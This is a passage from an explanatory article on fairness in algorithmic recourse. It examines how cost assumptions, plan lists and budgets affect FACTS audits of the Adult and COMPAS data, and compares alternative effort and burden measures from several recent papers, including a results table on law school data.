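Some subgroups are also tiny. In the COMPAS subgroup with the largest gap in the number of plans that worked for at least 70% of defendants, the percentages are consistent with only two white and six Black defendants.

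### How costs come back in

Ignoring costs means treating every plan on the list as equally available, so the auditor judges effort when choosing which plans to list. Kavouras and colleagues ruled out lowering someone's age or education, but allowed the plans to include marriage, growing older and, for COMPAS defendants, having fewer past offences. The finding against single men depends on marriage being on the list.

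An unrealistic plan can also hide a gap. In the race audit of Adult, the subgroup of unmarried private-sector workers aged 34 to 41 was rated perfectly fair under equal effectiveness. Getting married and making a capital gain of \$15,024 would reverse every refusal for white and non-white people alike, but few of them could make such a gain.

The same subgroup was the most unfair by equal choice with $\phi = 0.3$, because white people had ten more plans. Every plan listed for either group included getting married, and most of the white group's plans combined marriage with a different employer or age band. Near-duplicates like these raise a group's count. In the invented example, women have two plans that work for at least 30% of them and men have one. If the list also included raising savings by three bins and by four, which would also work for the men, men would have three plans and women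 would look worse off.

*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) uses equal effectiveness and equal choice as goals for a program that generates recommendations. Such a program could satisfy equal choice by adding near-copies of a plan, unless something else in its training discourages them.

The list of plans may favour one group because FACTS draws it from accepted people. In Cavus and Yardimci's tests on Adult, a linear model gave women the favourable prediction only 32% as often as men. A list drawn from such a population mostly reflects how men come to be accepted. A plan common among accepted women can still miss the 1% cut-off if few women are accepted.

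Budgets depend on costs more directly. Kavouras and colleagues set feature weights by hand, for example 10 for age, 5 for marital status, 5 for relationship and 4 for occupation. They calculated the cost of reversing the decision for half of each subgroup and used percentiles of the results as budgets, which gave 5, 10 and 18 for the audit by sex. Getting married changes both marital status and relationship, so it costs 10, which is why the single people look fairly treated at a budget of 5 and unfairly treated at 10. If getting married had cost only 5, the bias against men would have appeared at the budget of 5 too.

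The hardest assumption to remove is that a plan is equally difficult for both groups. FACTS tests only whether the model would accept the changed profile, not whether the person could make the change. If four of the five women who need a guarantor have nobody to ask, only 60% of the women have recourse, but FACTS would still report 100%.

Of the four errors in the GLOBE-CE example, FACTS therefore protects best against a wrong common scale, which the cost-free definitions eliminate. These definitions also remove explicit feature weights, but the list still has to separate realistic plans from unrealistic ones.

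### Other ways to define effort

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, keep costs but change what they compare. They doubt that it always makes sense to imagine a person's causal twin of another race, since race is bound up with so much else about a person. They hold race fixed and ask what other circumstances could explain a different decision. The counterfactual effort required of a refused person is

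$$\mathcal{L}\big(s,\; P(S^* \mid \hat Y^* = \text{accept},\ \hat Y = \text{refuse},\ x,\ a)\big)$$

Here $s$ holds the person's current values for the features that represent their opportunities, $S^*$ holds the values they might have had if accepted, $a$ is their protected characteristic, and $x$ their other features. The auditor chooses the cost function $\mathcal{L}$.

This measure compares people with the whole range of accepted alternatives instead of the nearest one. Suppose qualification scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an employer accepts anyone above 0. Under the paper's default assumption, a refused applicant's alternatives are all the scores above 0, which average 0.8. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance to that average, an applicant at −0.1 needs an effort of 0.9 and one at −1 needs 1.8. Their minimum costs are 0.1 and 1.0, so the second applicant's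 burden is twice the first's when measured by distance to the average, but ten times the first's when measured by minimum cost. The minimum is the better guide for someone who only needs to get accepted.

In simulated hiring data, Bynum and colleagues used a statistical distance between distributions as $\mathcal{L}$. Individuals faced more effort when one qualification was unevenly spread across age groups than when it was balanced, but the group-level measure was often lower in the uneven case. An auditor would need to choose whether to compare individuals or groups, as well as which cost to use.

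Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, avoid estimating the cost of future changes by measuring effort people have already made. They multiply the recent change in a feature by a factor for disadvantages outside the person's control, such as childhood poverty. For someone whose income went from \$60,000 to \$90,000 and then \$100,000, the measure uses only the latest change, \$10,000. In their experiment, people judging fairness gave more weight to how a record had changed over time than to its total. The measure still needs a number for disadvantage, and it counts a lucky pay rise as effort.

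By contrast, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) keeps the minimum weighted cost. In its mortgage data, refused women needed more effort than refused men even when the model met standard tests of equal predictions. The reweighting test that reversed the first GLOBE-CE result could also be applied to this finding.

### Counting people who are accepted or have no plan

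Most of these measures, including those in FACTS, cover only refused people. Suppose the average cost of recourse is 0.1 in each of two groups, but a lender refuses 10% of one and 50% of the other. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* multiplies the average by the refusal rate, which gives 0.01 and 0.05 per member. A stricter version counts only people whom the lender should have accepted.

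Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, combine acceptance, access to a plan and its cost in one measure of burden:

$$b(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if accepted} \\[2pt] \dfrac{e^{c/\lambda} - 1}{e^{c/\lambda} + 1} & \text{if refused, with a plan that costs } c \\[6pt] 1 & \text{if refused, with no plan} \end{cases}$$

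They set $\lambda = 0.1$, so a cost of 0.1 gives a burden of 0.46 and a cost of 0.3 gives 0.91. They define a person's excess burden as the amount by which their burden exceeds that of their causal twin in the other group, or zero if it doesn't. Their training method jointly minimises prediction errors, burden, excess burden and the difference in excess burden between groups.

The case for several criteria is strong. In a mortgage simulation, Boxer and Neill trained a model to equalise average costs, which reduced the gap between men and women to 0.011. But the model refused 90% of the women who deserved a mortgage and 70% of the men who did. Among these refused applicants, women were also less likely to have any plan. On law school data, after training for equal costs, the shares of refused Black and white applicants with a plan differed by 93 percentage points.

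| Law school data | Balanced error | Refused people with a plan | Gap in that share | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.414 | 77% | 51 points | 0.194 |
| Equal-cost training | 0.419 | 68% | 93 points | 0.149 |
| Boxer and Neill's method | 0.450 | 100% | 0 points | 0.119 |

Balanced error averages the error rates for people who should and should not be accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. The new method gave everyone a plan, but its balanced error was noticeably closer to 0.5. In the mortgage simulation, every model scored between 0.50 and 0.52, so the gains there come from models that were no better than guessing at telling good borrowers from bad.

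The burden formula also makes the common scale of costs matter again. If every cost doubles, the burden of a plan that cost 0.1 rises from 0.46 to 0.76, while the burden of having no plan stays at 1. Boxer and Neill set the costs themselves, using a range-scaled distance. They acknowledge that a single cost function is probably miscalibrated across groups and suggest using surveys to fit costs to individual users.
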